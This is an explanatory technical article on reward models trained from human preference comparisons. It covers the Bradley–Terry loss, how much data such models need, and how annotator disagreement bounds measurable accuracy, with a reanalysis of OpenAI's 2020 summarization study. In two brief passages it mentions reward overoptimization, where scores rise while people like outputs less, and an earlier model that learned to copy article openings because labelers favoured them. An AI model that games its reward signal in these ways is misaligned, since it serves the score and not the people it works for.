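# How Much Human Preference Data Reward Models Need, and the Ceiling Set by Annotator Disagreement

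## What a reward model learns from human comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that scores an AI system's responses. Developers train it to give higher scores to responses people prefer. It is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for steering a language model (a network that writes text one token, or word fragment, at a time) toward qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as tact, clarity or faithfulness in a summary. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the three basic steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. They then have the language model generate many responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF became widely known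 through ChatGPT and is now one part of "post-training", along with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

Preferences usually come from comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt and two responses and picks one. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried asking for absolute scores in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI study of the method on language models, but people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions. On synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Many people can also tell which of two answers is better even when they could not write a good one themselves.

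### From one choice to a training signal

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts and printed one of their harder comparisons. In the post, a woman planning her wedding writes that her mother left when she was 14, that she dreads crying in front of her future mother-in-law while trying on dresses, and that her likely bridesmaids are far away or quarrelsome. Summary A mentions doubts about trying on dresses and about whether the bridal party can get things done. Summary B mentions only the fear of crying and causing offence. A covers more, but the woman never quite said she had doubts about trying on dresses. B is accurate but misses most of the post. Four labelers chose A and three chose B.

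Seven votes on one pair is unusual, because the researchers normally paid for a single label per comparison to cover more pairs. Each labeler first wrote down what the summaries seemed to mean without seeing the post, then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The training loss uses only which summary the labeler preferred. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes the same simplification across the field. Some interfaces offer eight grades and others allow ties, but almost everyone trains on pairs of one "chosen" and one "rejected" response.

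To learn from such pairs, developers need a rule that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

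Suppose summary A scores 1 point above summary B. Then $\sigma(1)=1/(1+e^{-1})\approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that 73% of people would choose A. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings work on the same principle, as *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) points out. The gap between two players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of how often one will beat the other.

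A reward model predicts which of two responses people will prefer using only the difference between the responses' scores. Adding ten points to every score would leave every prediction unchanged, so a score of 4 means nothing on its own. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged 0.

Training consists of making the observed choices more probable under this formula. For each comparison, with $y_c$ the chosen and $y_r$ the rejected response, the loss is

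$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If the reward model scores A higher than B by 1 and the labeler chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the labeler chose B, it is 1.31. Training then changes the network's parameters slightly to reduce the loss. The push on the score difference equals the probability the model gave to the choice the labeler did not make, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so less expected labels push harder. With all seven votes on the wedding post in the data, four pushes toward A and three toward B would balance at a difference of $\log(4/3)\approx 0.29$, which corresponds to a predicted 57% for A. With only one vote, the data doesn't show that the pair was contested, and the reward model has to learn that from similar pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, describes this procedure as logistic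 regression (the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome) on score differences.

### From the score to the language model

Once the reward model exists, no human needs to read each new response. Stiennon and colleagues had a language model write summaries, scored them, and used a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO to make high-scoring summaries more likely. The quantity they maximized was

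$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the language model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term charges the language model for drifting away from its starting point. It keeps the model's writing varied, and it keeps the summaries close to the kind the reward model saw in training, where its scores deserve some trust. Push too far and overoptimization sets in: the score goes on rising while people like the results less.

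Developers can also use the reward model in a simpler way, without training a new language model. They sample, say, 64 responses, score them all and keep the best. In both uses the reward model substitutes for the annotators, so the result doesn't reflect anything it failed to learn from them.

### Accuracy, agreement and chance

Developers measure a reward model's accuracy as the share of comparisons held out of training in which it scores the chosen response higher. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends this test over reading raw scores. It also recommends checking calibration (whether responses given a 73% chance of being preferred are preferred 73% of the time) and the resulting downstream behaviour.

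Picking at random between two responses matches the human choice 50% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues showed their labelers four texts at a time, which lowers the chance rate to 25%. The researchers agreed with each other on about 60% of those four-way choices, which is much further above chance than 60% agreement on pairs would be.

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two independently drawn annotators make the same choice. In the training data of Stiennon and colleagues it was 72%. Random choices would agree 50% of the time, so 72% is less than halfway from chance to unanimity. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. A reward model's accuracy is therefore meaningful only when compared with the agreement rate on the same kind of pairs.

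People who share the same instructions still disagree a lot, for several reasons. Ziegler and colleagues observed that their questions had no unambiguous right answer, especially when the texts were similar. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) adds subjective judgment and cognitive bias. Two-way data can't distinguish these causes from each other or from simple mistakes, because each appears only as the opposite label. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, disagreement approaches zero as the score difference grows. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* corrected for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers are right by chance, which leaves a 5% error rate on even the most lopsided pair.

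The majority preference is the response that most of the annotator population would choose for a given pair. Label noise is any departure of a single label from the majority preference, whatever the cause. If the seven votes on the wedding post mirror the wider population, A is the majority preference and the three votes for B are label noise. Calling those votes noise doesn't imply that the three labelers judged badly, since they may have cared more about accuracy than coverage. Lambert lists whether such disagreement is noise or signal as an open question in the field. Voting does remove some of it. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common answer of three labelers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%.

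A reward model that always picked the majority preference would still be marked wrong whenever the held-out label came from an annotator in the minority. Annotator disagreement therefore sets a ceiling below 100% on any predictor's accuracy.

### What the network knows before the first comparison

Researchers build reward models for language from pretrained language models rather than training them from scratch on comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues did this because a reward model "needs to understand language", and replaced the pretrained model's output with a randomly initialized layer that turns the network's internal representation of a text into one number. Stiennon and colleagues did the same with models already trained on 200 to 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia, and then on many human-written summaries. Such a network has had ample opportunity to learn about tone,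 topic and much of what makes a text coherent before it is trained on any comparisons. The comparisons then teach it which of these features should raise or lower the score.

A reward model trained on human comparisons also keeps some of the leanings of the language model it was built from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on identical comparisons with identical settings, starting from two different language models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. They then had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. The Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words of achievement and independence, while the Gemma-based ones favored words of love and friendship. In a run on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed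 early in training but then persisted. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from the other two at that size. One-word answers are an unusual test, probably far from anything the comparisons covered, so the result shows how the base model's leanings affect scores where the comparisons give little guidance.

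### Two readings of a small dataset

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on about 65,000 comparisons. They tested the larger one, with 6.7 billion parameters, on summaries of news articles, which were not in its training comparisons. It agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as two labelers agreed with each other (66.9%). Ziegler and colleagues needed even less data for simple matters of style. People preferred a language model fine-tuned on 20,000 human choices over one fine-tuned on 5,000 only 52% or 53% of the time.

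Given the length limits on posts and summaries, all the text in the 65,000 comparisons comes to under 40 million tokens. That is at least 5,000 times less than the same models were pretrained on, and pretraining has since grown to trillions of tokens. The human choices themselves contain even less data. Each choice between two responses carries at most one bit, so all of them together would fit into about 8 kilobytes. Yet training on this little data brings a reward model close to the rate at which people agree with each other.

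One interpretation is that the value signal is simple because what people like in a response depends on a modest number of features that the pretrained network already represents. A few thousand comparisons are then enough to learn how much each feature matters, and accuracy levels off because the reward model has learned nearly all there is to learn.

The other explanation is that noisy labels cause the flattening. Human preferences may be intricate, but individual noisy choices reveal the finer details very slowly. A label that departs from the majority preference 27% of the time carries only about 0.16 bits of information about what the majority prefers, so it takes around six such labels to match a clean one. On this account, the reward model learns coarse preferences quickly, but noise obscures the fine ones, and the model stops improving with much still unlearned.

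Both readings predict the same flat curve when researchers plot accuracy measured against single labels. They predict different results if researchers change the labels and measure accuracy against the majority preference.

Researchers could make the labels cleaner by having several annotators vote on each of the same pairs. If the signal is simple, an existing reward model should already agree closely with the votes, since many of its apparent errors were cases where an annotator departed from the majority. Retraining on the votes would reach the same accuracy with fewer comparisons but improve it little. If noise is the obstacle, the existing model should still make many mistakes when judged against the votes, and retraining should remove a good share of them.

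Collecting more labels of the same quality is a weaker test. Accuracy should stop improving if the signal is simple, but if the labels are noisy, it should keep rising slightly with each doubling of the comparisons, because random errors slowly average out. Such a slow climb is hard to tell from a plateau over the two or three doublings that most budgets allow. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a simulation with 300,000 labels, 33.6% of them flipped by noise. The scaling trend from the noise-free runs survived with a slightly looser fit, and the paper hypothesizes that noisy labels need larger samples before the trend emerges cleanly.

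Choosing comparisons more carefully is another way to test why accuracy plateaus. If the signal is simple, well-chosen pairs should bring the reward model to the same plateau sooner. If the labels are noisy, the result depends on how the pairs are chosen. Pairs on which the reward model is unsure are often pairs on which people disagree, and those have the least reliable labels. Training on pairs where people agree but the reward model is wrong should raise its accuracy above the old plateau.

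A reward model's accuracy can also level off because the network lacks an ability the task requires, rather than because of the annotators' values or their labels. For example, judging a summary requires noticing when it misstates the post, and a network that can't do this won't learn to from a few thousand more comparisons, even with clean labels. A stronger pretrained model should then raise accuracy on the same comparisons.

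## How annotator disagreement limits measurable accuracy

If two people make the same choice on only 73% of pairs, it seems that a reward model can't match people's choices more than 73% of the time. Researchers in many branches of machine learning have made this argument. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), for example, compares automatic classifiers with human annotators in 13 languages, and its main hypothesis is that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance.

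A perfect reward model, meaning one that always picks the majority preference, can have a measured accuracy higher than the rate at which annotators agree with each other. When two annotators disagree, either of them may have departed from the majority preference, whereas the model mismatches an annotator's label only when that annotator has. How far accuracy can exceed the agreement rate depends on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs, which can't be determined from the agreement rate alone.

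### From the agreement rate to the accuracy ceiling

Take one pair of responses and let $p$ be the share of annotators who prefer the first. Two independent annotators both choose the first with probability $p^2$ and both choose the second with probability $(1-p)^2$. Averaging over all the pairs in a dataset gives the agreement rate:

$$A=\mathbb{E}\big[p^2+(1-p)^2\big].$$

A predictor has to commit to one response. Its best choice is the one most annotators prefer, which matches a random annotator's label with probability $\max(p,1-p)$. The accuracy ceiling is the average of that:

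$$C=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(p,1-p)\big].$$

The two are easier to compare in terms of the lead, $d=|2p-1|$, which is the majority's share minus the minority's. An even split has a lead of 0, an 84 to 16 split has a lead of 0.68, and unanimity has a lead of 1. A little algebra turns $\max(p,1-p)$ into $(1+d)/2$ and $p^2+(1-p)^2$ into $(1+d^2)/2$. So

$$2C-1=\mathbb{E}[d],\qquad 2A-1=\mathbb{E}[d^2].$$

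Both bounds follow from these two equations. Since $d$ lies between 0 and 1, its square is never larger than $d$ itself, so $A\le C$. And since the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, $(2C-1)^2\le 2A-1$. Together,

$$A\;\le\; C\;\le\;\frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

The accuracy ceiling equals the agreement rate only if annotators are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair, and it reaches the upper bound only if the majority's margin over the minority is the same on every pair.

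An agreement rate of $A=73\%$ is compatible with an accuracy ceiling of either 84% or 73%, depending on how disagreement is spread across pairs. The upper bound is $(1+\sqrt{0.46})/2\approx 84\%$. A dataset reaches it when every pair splits annotators 84 to 16, because two annotators then agree $0.84^2+0.16^2\approx 73\%$ of the time. If annotators are instead unanimous on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, they agree on all of the 46% and half of the remaining 54%, which is also 73%. No model can predict those random choices better than chance, so the ceiling in this case is $46\%+27\%=73\%$.

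Real datasets presumably lie between these extremes. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and the score differences between paired responses are normally distributed, an agreement rate of 73% implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 and a ceiling between 80% and 81%.

Four labels per pair are enough to distinguish two extreme cases, one where annotators split by the same margin on every pair and one where every pair is either unanimous or evenly divided. The test is how often the majority vote of three annotators matches the fourth annotator's label. In the first case, if the split is 84 to 16, the vote matches 79% of the time, compared with 73% for a single annotator. In the second, voting doesn't improve agreement. In the summarization study by Stiennon and colleagues, voting raised labelers' agreement with the researchers by five points, from 72%, and the same margin on every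 pair would have raised it by six. The accuracy ceiling for those summaries was therefore probably well above 72%, although the researchers may not have judged exactly as another labeler would.

### A result from 1967

The same inequality appears in an early theorem about pattern recognition. Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, studied a rule that classifies a new case by copying the label of the most similar past case. With unlimited data, the most similar past case is practically identical to the new one, so copying its label is like asking a second annotator about the same pair. The rule's error rate $R$ is then the disagreement rate, $1-A$. The lowest error rate any rule could achieve, $R^*$, is $1-C$. Cover and Hart showed that

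$$R^*\;\le\; R\;\le\; 2R^*(1-R^*).$$

Substituting $1-A$ and $1-C$ and solving for $C$ gives the bounds above. With 27% disagreement, the lowest possible error is between 16% and 27%. Cover and Hart's proof needed some smoothness conditions. Devroye (1981) removed them in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* by proving the inequality for all distributions. When annotators label the same pair, the inequality doesn't require unlimited data either.

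The theorem shows that the agreement rate is a modest target, because a rule can reach it by copying a single existing label. A reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons averages over many labels, so it can do better.

### Models that exceed the agreement rate

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested the common claim with simulations. In the simplest one, two simulated annotators label cases that differ in a single number $x$, and each gives a positive label with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with $x$ as the score difference. Each annotator labels half of 1,000 training cases, and both label the same 100 test cases. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to the training labels and repeated the procedure 100 times.

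The regression model matched the annotators better than they matched each other. Its average F1 score (which balances missed positives against false ones) was 0.67, compared with 0.58 between annotators. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored about 0.35 and the annotators 0.16. The formulas above give an agreement rate of about 59% and a ceiling of about 67.5% for this set-up, so the model had essentially reached the ceiling.

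Richie and colleagues then made the simulation less favorable to the model. They gave the annotators different thresholds, changed how consistently they answered, hid from the model a second variable that the annotators used, and had some models sample their answers from their predicted probabilities. The model beat the agreement rate in 46 of the 54 combinations. All eight failures involved the hidden variable, and in seven of them the model also sampled its answers. Different thresholds helped the model because it learned a compromise between the two annotators, which was closer to each of them than they were to each other.

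A reward model that picks the higher-scoring response doesn't choose at random, so its main risk in these simulations is a hidden variable, something that annotators notice but the network can't detect. Richie and colleagues suggest that hidden variables help explain why the claim that agreement limits accuracy survived so long. Older language models missed much of what annotators noticed and usually scored below the agreement rate. Datasets with higher agreement also tend to be easier to predict, which makes agreement look like a limit. But Richie and colleagues also point to 20 published systems, described in six papers, that had already exceeded the agreement rate. The mistake has also led to extra work. Researchers collected new human ratings for SimLex-999, a benchmark of word similarity, partly because models had reached the supposed ceiling on older benchmarks.

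The bounds assume that annotators judge independently, with nothing but the pair in common. If two annotators see the responses in the same order and always choose the one on the left, they agree every time. But a reward model that doesn't know the order can't do better than 50%, so the bound $A\le C$ fails. The annotators must also be exchangeable, meaning that the people whose agreement researchers measure and the people who supply the test labels come from the same pool. Stable differences in taste within the pool don't invalidate the bounds, but if experts measure the agreement and crowdworkers label the test, $A$ describes the wrong group. Finally, the formulas allow no ties. If researchers discard the pairs that annotators call equal, they remove many contested cases, and both $A$ and $C$ rise without any change in people's judgment.

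### How single labels hide progress

Noise in the test labels also compresses the differences between reward models. Let $q$ be the share of pairs on which a reward model picks the majority preference, and suppose for now that every pair has the same majority share $m$. The reward model earns a match in two ways. It can pick the majority preference and meet a label from the majority, or pick the other response and meet a label from the minority. Measured accuracy is therefore

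$$M=qm+(1-q)(1-m),\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{M-(1-m)}{2m-1}.$$

If a single annotator matches the majority preference on $m=84\%$ of pairs, and a reward model's measured accuracy equals the annotator agreement rate of $M=73\%$, then the model matches the majority preference on $q=0.57/0.68\approx 84\%$ of pairs. This is as often as a single annotator does, and the model still disagrees with the majority on about one pair in six.

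| Measured accuracy | Majority match if every pair splits 84 to 16 | Accuracy on unanimous pairs if 46% of pairs are unanimous and the rest are coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 72% |
| 65% | 72% | 83% |
| 70% | 79% | 93% |
| 73% | 84% | 100% |
| 80% | 94% | impossible |

If annotators split 84 to 16 on every pair, each point of measured accuracy corresponds to about 1.5 points of agreement with the majority. A rise in measured accuracy from 70% to 73% therefore removes more than a fifth of the reward model's disagreements with the majority. A rise of that size is easy to miss on a test of 1,000 comparisons, where the standard error of a measured accuracy near 73% is 1.4 points.

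The correction is much less reliable when the majority's lead varies between pairs. Picking the minority's response lowers expected accuracy by the lead $d$, so ten mistakes on pairs that split 55 to 45 lower it as much as one mistake on a unanimous pair. Suppose a reward model scores 73% on the Bradley–Terry dataset described earlier, where the ceiling is between 80% and 81%. It matches the majority preference on about 88% of pairs if its mistakes are spread evenly, but on only about 68% if they all fall on the closest pairs. Mistakes on the closest pairs matter less to users, since nearly half the annotators would have made the same choice. Anyone who reports a corrected accuracy should say which pattern they assumed.

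*TripScore* (Qu, Xiao et al., 2025) applied a correction of this kind to an automatic scoring system for travel plans. Three travel experts judged each of 1,468 pairs of plans, and two experts agreed 71.69% of the time on average. Experts could also answer that neither plan was satisfactory, so the paper used a three-option formula that assumes errors fall equally on the two wrong options. This formula implies that a typical expert matches the true preference 83.9% of the time, compared with 82.9% under the two-option formula above. The scoring system matched the experts on 60.29% of pairs, which the correction raised to 68.9%.

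That corrected figure is probably too high. The formula assumes that each test label comes from one expert, but the 60.29% is accuracy against majority votes of three experts, which are less noisy, on pairs where one plan clearly won. Correcting for three-vote labels and two options gives about 62%.

Qu and colleagues checked their noise model by predicting how often all three experts would agree. They predicted 59.4% and observed 59.0%, but this match is weaker support than it looks. If two annotators agree at a rate of $A$ and there are only two options, all three agree at a rate of $(3A-1)/2$, no matter how the splits vary from pair to pair. Here that would be 57.5%. A dataset that mixed unanimous pairs with pairs on which annotators choose at random would therefore have matched the prediction almost as well as one where every pair is equally contested.

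### Scoring against a panel

Many benchmarks score models against a majority vote instead of a single label, which can raise the ceiling. If annotators split 84 to 16 on every pair, a perfect reward model would score 93% against a vote of three annotators and 97% against a vote of five, because that is how often the vote matches the majority preference. If they are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the best possible score stays at 73%, because a vote on an evenly split pair is as random as a single label.

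Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, therefore keeps the ceilings for these tests separate and adds a third test, in which the model must predict the whole distribution of people's answers. On that test, a model that correctly predicts a 60 to 40 split scores better than one that assigns all the probability to the majority answer. A ceiling calculated for one test doesn't apply to the others.

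Another approach is to measure how well one member of a panel predicts the others. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) collected judgments of AI-generated graphic designs from two panels of five professional designers. They report that a single designer matches the majority of the other four 74.1% of the time, and they treat this as a ceiling for models trained on the data. But they calculate this figure as the average share of the five votes that went to the winning design, so each designer's own vote helps decide the majority it is compared with.

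Five people flipping coins show how large this bias is. They split 5 to 0 with probability 1/16, 4 to 1 with probability 5/16, and 3 to 2 with probability 10/16. The average share on the winning side is

$$\tfrac{1}{16}\times 1+\tfrac{5}{16}\times 0.8+\tfrac{10}{16}\times 0.6=68.75\%.$$

Raters who chose at random would match the majority of their own five-person panel 68.75% of the time. Zhu and colleagues give this value as 62.5%, but that is the probability of a 3 to 2 split. Their first ceiling, 74.1%, is therefore only about five points above the level for random raters. They also report a second ceiling, 76.7%, for a predictor that gets every 5 to 0 and 4 to 1 pair right and half of the 3 to 2 pairs. This ceiling would also be 68.75% if the raters chose at random.

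The vote counts allow a better estimate. The designers were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split 4 to 1 on 36.1%, and split 3 to 2 on 46.6%. Two randomly chosen designers therefore agreed 57.6% of the time, and by the upper bound derived above, no predictor could match single designers more than 69.5% of the time. The majority vote matched a single designer 74.1% of the time, but this falls to about 60% when that designer's own vote is left out of the majority and a 2 to 2 tie counts as half a match.

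This means that the small network Zhu and colleagues trained on the designers' preferences, which reached 61.1% accuracy, performs about as well as a human designer, even though it seems to fall 13 points short. A better model could still score much higher. If the favored design had the same lead in every pair, a perfect predictor would match a five-person vote 83% of the time. Zhu and colleagues advise readers to suspect leaked test data whenever accuracy exceeds 78%, but a very good model could exceed that without any leak.

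Small panels also distort direct estimates of the accuracy ceiling. A pair with a true split of 60 to 40 often gets three identical votes, so calculating $\max(p,1-p)$ from the observed votes makes the pair look unanimous and the estimated ceiling too high. Inoshita measured the problem on GoEmotions, a dataset of short texts with about 3.4 annotators each. Estimates of the share of the same classifier's errors due to unavoidable disagreement ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%, depending on the statistical method. The only claim that survived all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about 33% of the errors were unavoidable. One of the safeguards is simple enough for any benchmark to adopt. It estimates the ceiling from half of the annotators and tests the model against the other half, so that no vote is used for both.

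### What noise costs during training

A reward model can match the majority preference on every pair even if noise in the test labels limits its measured accuracy to 84%. It can do so even when all its training labels are just as noisy, because random errors average out over enough labels.

In *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, Kearns studied learning algorithms that rely on averages over many examples and never on any individual one. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), this work led to many efficient algorithms that can reach any desired accuracy despite random label flips, as long as the flip rate stays clearly below one half. But an adversary who chooses which examples to corrupt can keep the learner's error at roughly the noise rate, however much data the learner has.

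Annotators' departures from the majority preference are closer to random flips. By definition, fewer than half of the annotators depart from it on any pair that isn't an exact tie, so enough labels will reveal it. A habit that most annotators share, such as favoring longer answers, doesn't count as noise here because it is part of the majority preference, and the reward model will learn it too.

Noise does raise the number of labels a learner needs. Suppose a developer wants to know whether people like responses that include an example. Among pairs where only one response has an example, that response is the majority preference in 60% and the other response in 40%, a difference of 20 points. If labels depart from the majority preference at a rate $\eta=16\%$, the response with an example wins only 56.8% of the labels, and the difference shrinks to 13.6 points. In general, noise multiplies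 it by $1-2\eta$, which here is 0.68. The sampling error of the measured difference is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ labels, with or without noise. So keeping the same ratio of signal to error takes

$$\frac{1}{(1-2\eta)^2}=\frac{1}{0.68^2}\approx 2.2$$

times as many labels. To put the difference two standard errors away from zero, the developer would need about 100 clean labels or about 216 noisy ones.

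Noise also lowers the information in each label. At noise rate $\eta$, a label carries at most $1-H(\eta)$ bits about the majority preference, where $H(\eta)=-\eta\log_2\eta-(1-\eta)\log_2(1-\eta)$. At a 16% noise rate, the limit is about 0.37 bits.

Confusing the disagreement rate with the noise rate overstates the effect of label noise. If every pair splits 84 to 16, two annotators disagree 27% of the time, but each departs from the majority preference only 16% of the time. Using 27% as the noise rate would raise the estimated multiplier from 2.2 to 4.7 and cut the estimated information per label from 0.37 bits to 0.16.

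Pairs also vary widely around the average. When annotators split 55 to 45 on a pair, the multiplier is 100 and each label carries less than 0.01 bits. Noise could therefore make a learning curve look flat even though learning has not stopped.

Developers can also build an estimate of the noise rate into the training loss. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) does this for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper proves a limit on how much worse the resulting model can be than the best one. In its experiments, the noise-adjusted loss significantly outperformed both standard DPO and a common remedy that softens every label by a fixed amount.

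Another remedy is to collect several labels for each pair and take the majority vote. With 16% noise, a vote of three is wrong about 7% of the time, which lowers the multiplier from 2.2 to 1.3. But each vote uses three labels, so matching one clean label takes about 4.0 labels with voting and 2.2 without it. If new pairs are cheap to generate, a reward model learns more from a fixed annotation budget when developers spend it on single labels for new pairs. Voting is more useful on the test set, where it raises the ceiling and makes real differences between reward models easier to see.

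## OpenAI's summarization comparisons, 2020

The claim that reward models agree with people almost as often as people agree with each other goes back to a study by Stiennon and colleagues, published two years before ChatGPT. The study covers one narrow task, summarizing Reddit posts.

### Training people to agree

Gleave and Irving recount in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) that Ziegler and colleagues had earlier collected 60,000 comparisons between summaries of articles, but the resulting model learned to copy the articles' opening sentences. Labelers under time pressure had favored copied text because they could quickly be sure it was accurate. Stiennon and colleagues collected about as many comparisons, 64,832, but supervised the labeling far more closely.

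Many Reddit users end a long post with a short summary marked TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"). From about 3 million such posts, the researchers kept 123,169 whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. About two-thirds of these posts are about relationships. Labelers had to pick the summary that better conveyed the post to someone who would read only the summary. Their instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance (essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style) and stated that there was no hard rule for trading them off.

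According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, about 80 contractors compared the summaries. They were paid by the hour, so they earned nothing extra by rushing. New labelers first judged a shared set of summary pairs. After judging some of the pairs, they were immediately shown which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only labelers who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. After that, 10% to 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, which the researchers used to track agreement and show labelers where they differed. They fired the weakest performers. Labelers could discuss hard cases in a chat room, during office hours or on a video call.

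The researchers defined a good summary by their own judgment and kept labelers who shared it, which partly explains the agreement rate in this study. The labels therefore probably reflect a narrower range of tastes than those of a random sample of Reddit readers would have.

On pairs of summaries from one 1.3-billion-parameter model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, with a standard error of 2 points. Researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, with a standard error of 4 points, so the difference is within sampling error. Labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time in the training data and 73% in the study's main evaluation. Agreement among researchers reached about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons, compared with 65% to 80% otherwise, so some of the disagreement must have come from details that one person noticed and another missed. The bounds on the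 accuracy ceiling don't apply to the 95% figure, because researchers who had discussed the comparisons were no longer judging independently.

### Seven model sizes and eight times the data

Stiennon and colleagues then trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model size raised it by about 1.8. They wrote that the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data "begins approaching the accuracy of a single human".

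Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons takes three doublings, which add about 3.3 points of accuracy. Going from the smallest model to the largest takes more than six doublings, which add about 11 points. Doubling the model's size raised accuracy as much as tripling the data.

The 6.7-billion-parameter model scored about 70% on pairs of summaries from the study's ordinary fine-tuned models. If its accuracy in the scaling experiment was similar, it would have scored about 67% when trained on only 8,000 comparisons. The first 8,000 comparisons would then have raised its accuracy to 17 points above chance, and the next 56,000 would have added only three more points. Results like this make small preference datasets look sufficient.

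The effect of model size is harder to explain by the annotators alone. Larger models were trained on the same labels, reflecting the same values, yet they scored higher at every step. The smaller models, at least, were therefore well short of any ceiling set by disagreement. They may have been unable to process the posts well enough, or they may have needed more examples to learn what a larger model already represented.

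The researchers tried dropping labels that people had given with low confidence and leaving out labelers with poor agreement rates. Neither helped. Low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than confident ones did, but it was still better to include them. This is what one would expect if each noisy label carries a little information. At 1.1 points per doubling, discarding half the data loses about a point, so filtering helps only if the cleaner labels in the remaining half add more than that.

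### Near a single labeler, below a vote

For a fuller comparison with people, Stiennon and colleagues used pairs in which the same model wrote both summaries, which are hard to judge. By contrast, about 44% of pairs in the training data compared a machine-written summary with the human one, according to the study's label counts. The table gives the share of single labels that each predictor matched, with standard errors.

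| Source of both summaries | Another labeler | Vote of several labelers | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B fine-tuned model, Reddit | 68.6% ± 1.7 | 74.4% ± 2.0 | 65.8% ± 2.0 | 70.8% ± 1.8 |
| 6.7B fine-tuned model, Reddit | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 73.1% ± 2.9 | 67.5% ± 1.1 | 69.7% ± 1.1 |
| 6.7B model after RLHF, Reddit | 60.4% ± 5.9 | 66.0% ± 7.6 | 57.4% ± 2.0 | 62.3% ± 2.1 |
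| 6.7B fine-tuned model, news | 66.9% ± 4.3 | 74.5% ± 6.8 | 64.8% ± 1.4 | 66.5% ± 1.3 |

The larger reward model agreed with labelers about as often as another labeler did. Its agreement rate was higher in two rows and lower in two, and all four differences are within sampling error. In the Reddit rows, its rate was 5.0, 2.2 and 4.9 points higher than the smaller reward model's. The slope of 1.8 points per doubling of model size predicts a gap of 4.3 points, so the two sets of results are consistent.

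The column of votes shows that the accuracy ceiling was higher than this. A vote of other labelers is a predictor, and no predictor can beat the ceiling except by luck, so the ceiling in the first row is probably at least 74%. The bounds derived from the agreement rate put it at no more than 80.5%. The 6.7-billion-parameter model scored 70.8%.

The gap is wider when researchers supply the test labels. On the same kind of pairs, the reward model matched a researcher 78.0% of the time, and a single labeler did so 77.7% of the time. A vote of labelers reached 84.4%, about as high as the bounds allow when researchers agree with each other 73% of the time. The standard errors are 2 to 4 points, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

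On news articles, the reward model's 66.5% nearly equals the 66.9% agreement rate, but the same bounds allow a ceiling as high as 79%. Shifting the agreement rate by one standard error moves this upper bound to 75% or 83%. Under the Bradley–Terry model with normally distributed score differences, the ceiling would be about 75%. Gleave and Irving retrained reward models on the same data and judged that the randomness of people's choices varied greatly from pair to pair, which favors an estimate below the upper bound.

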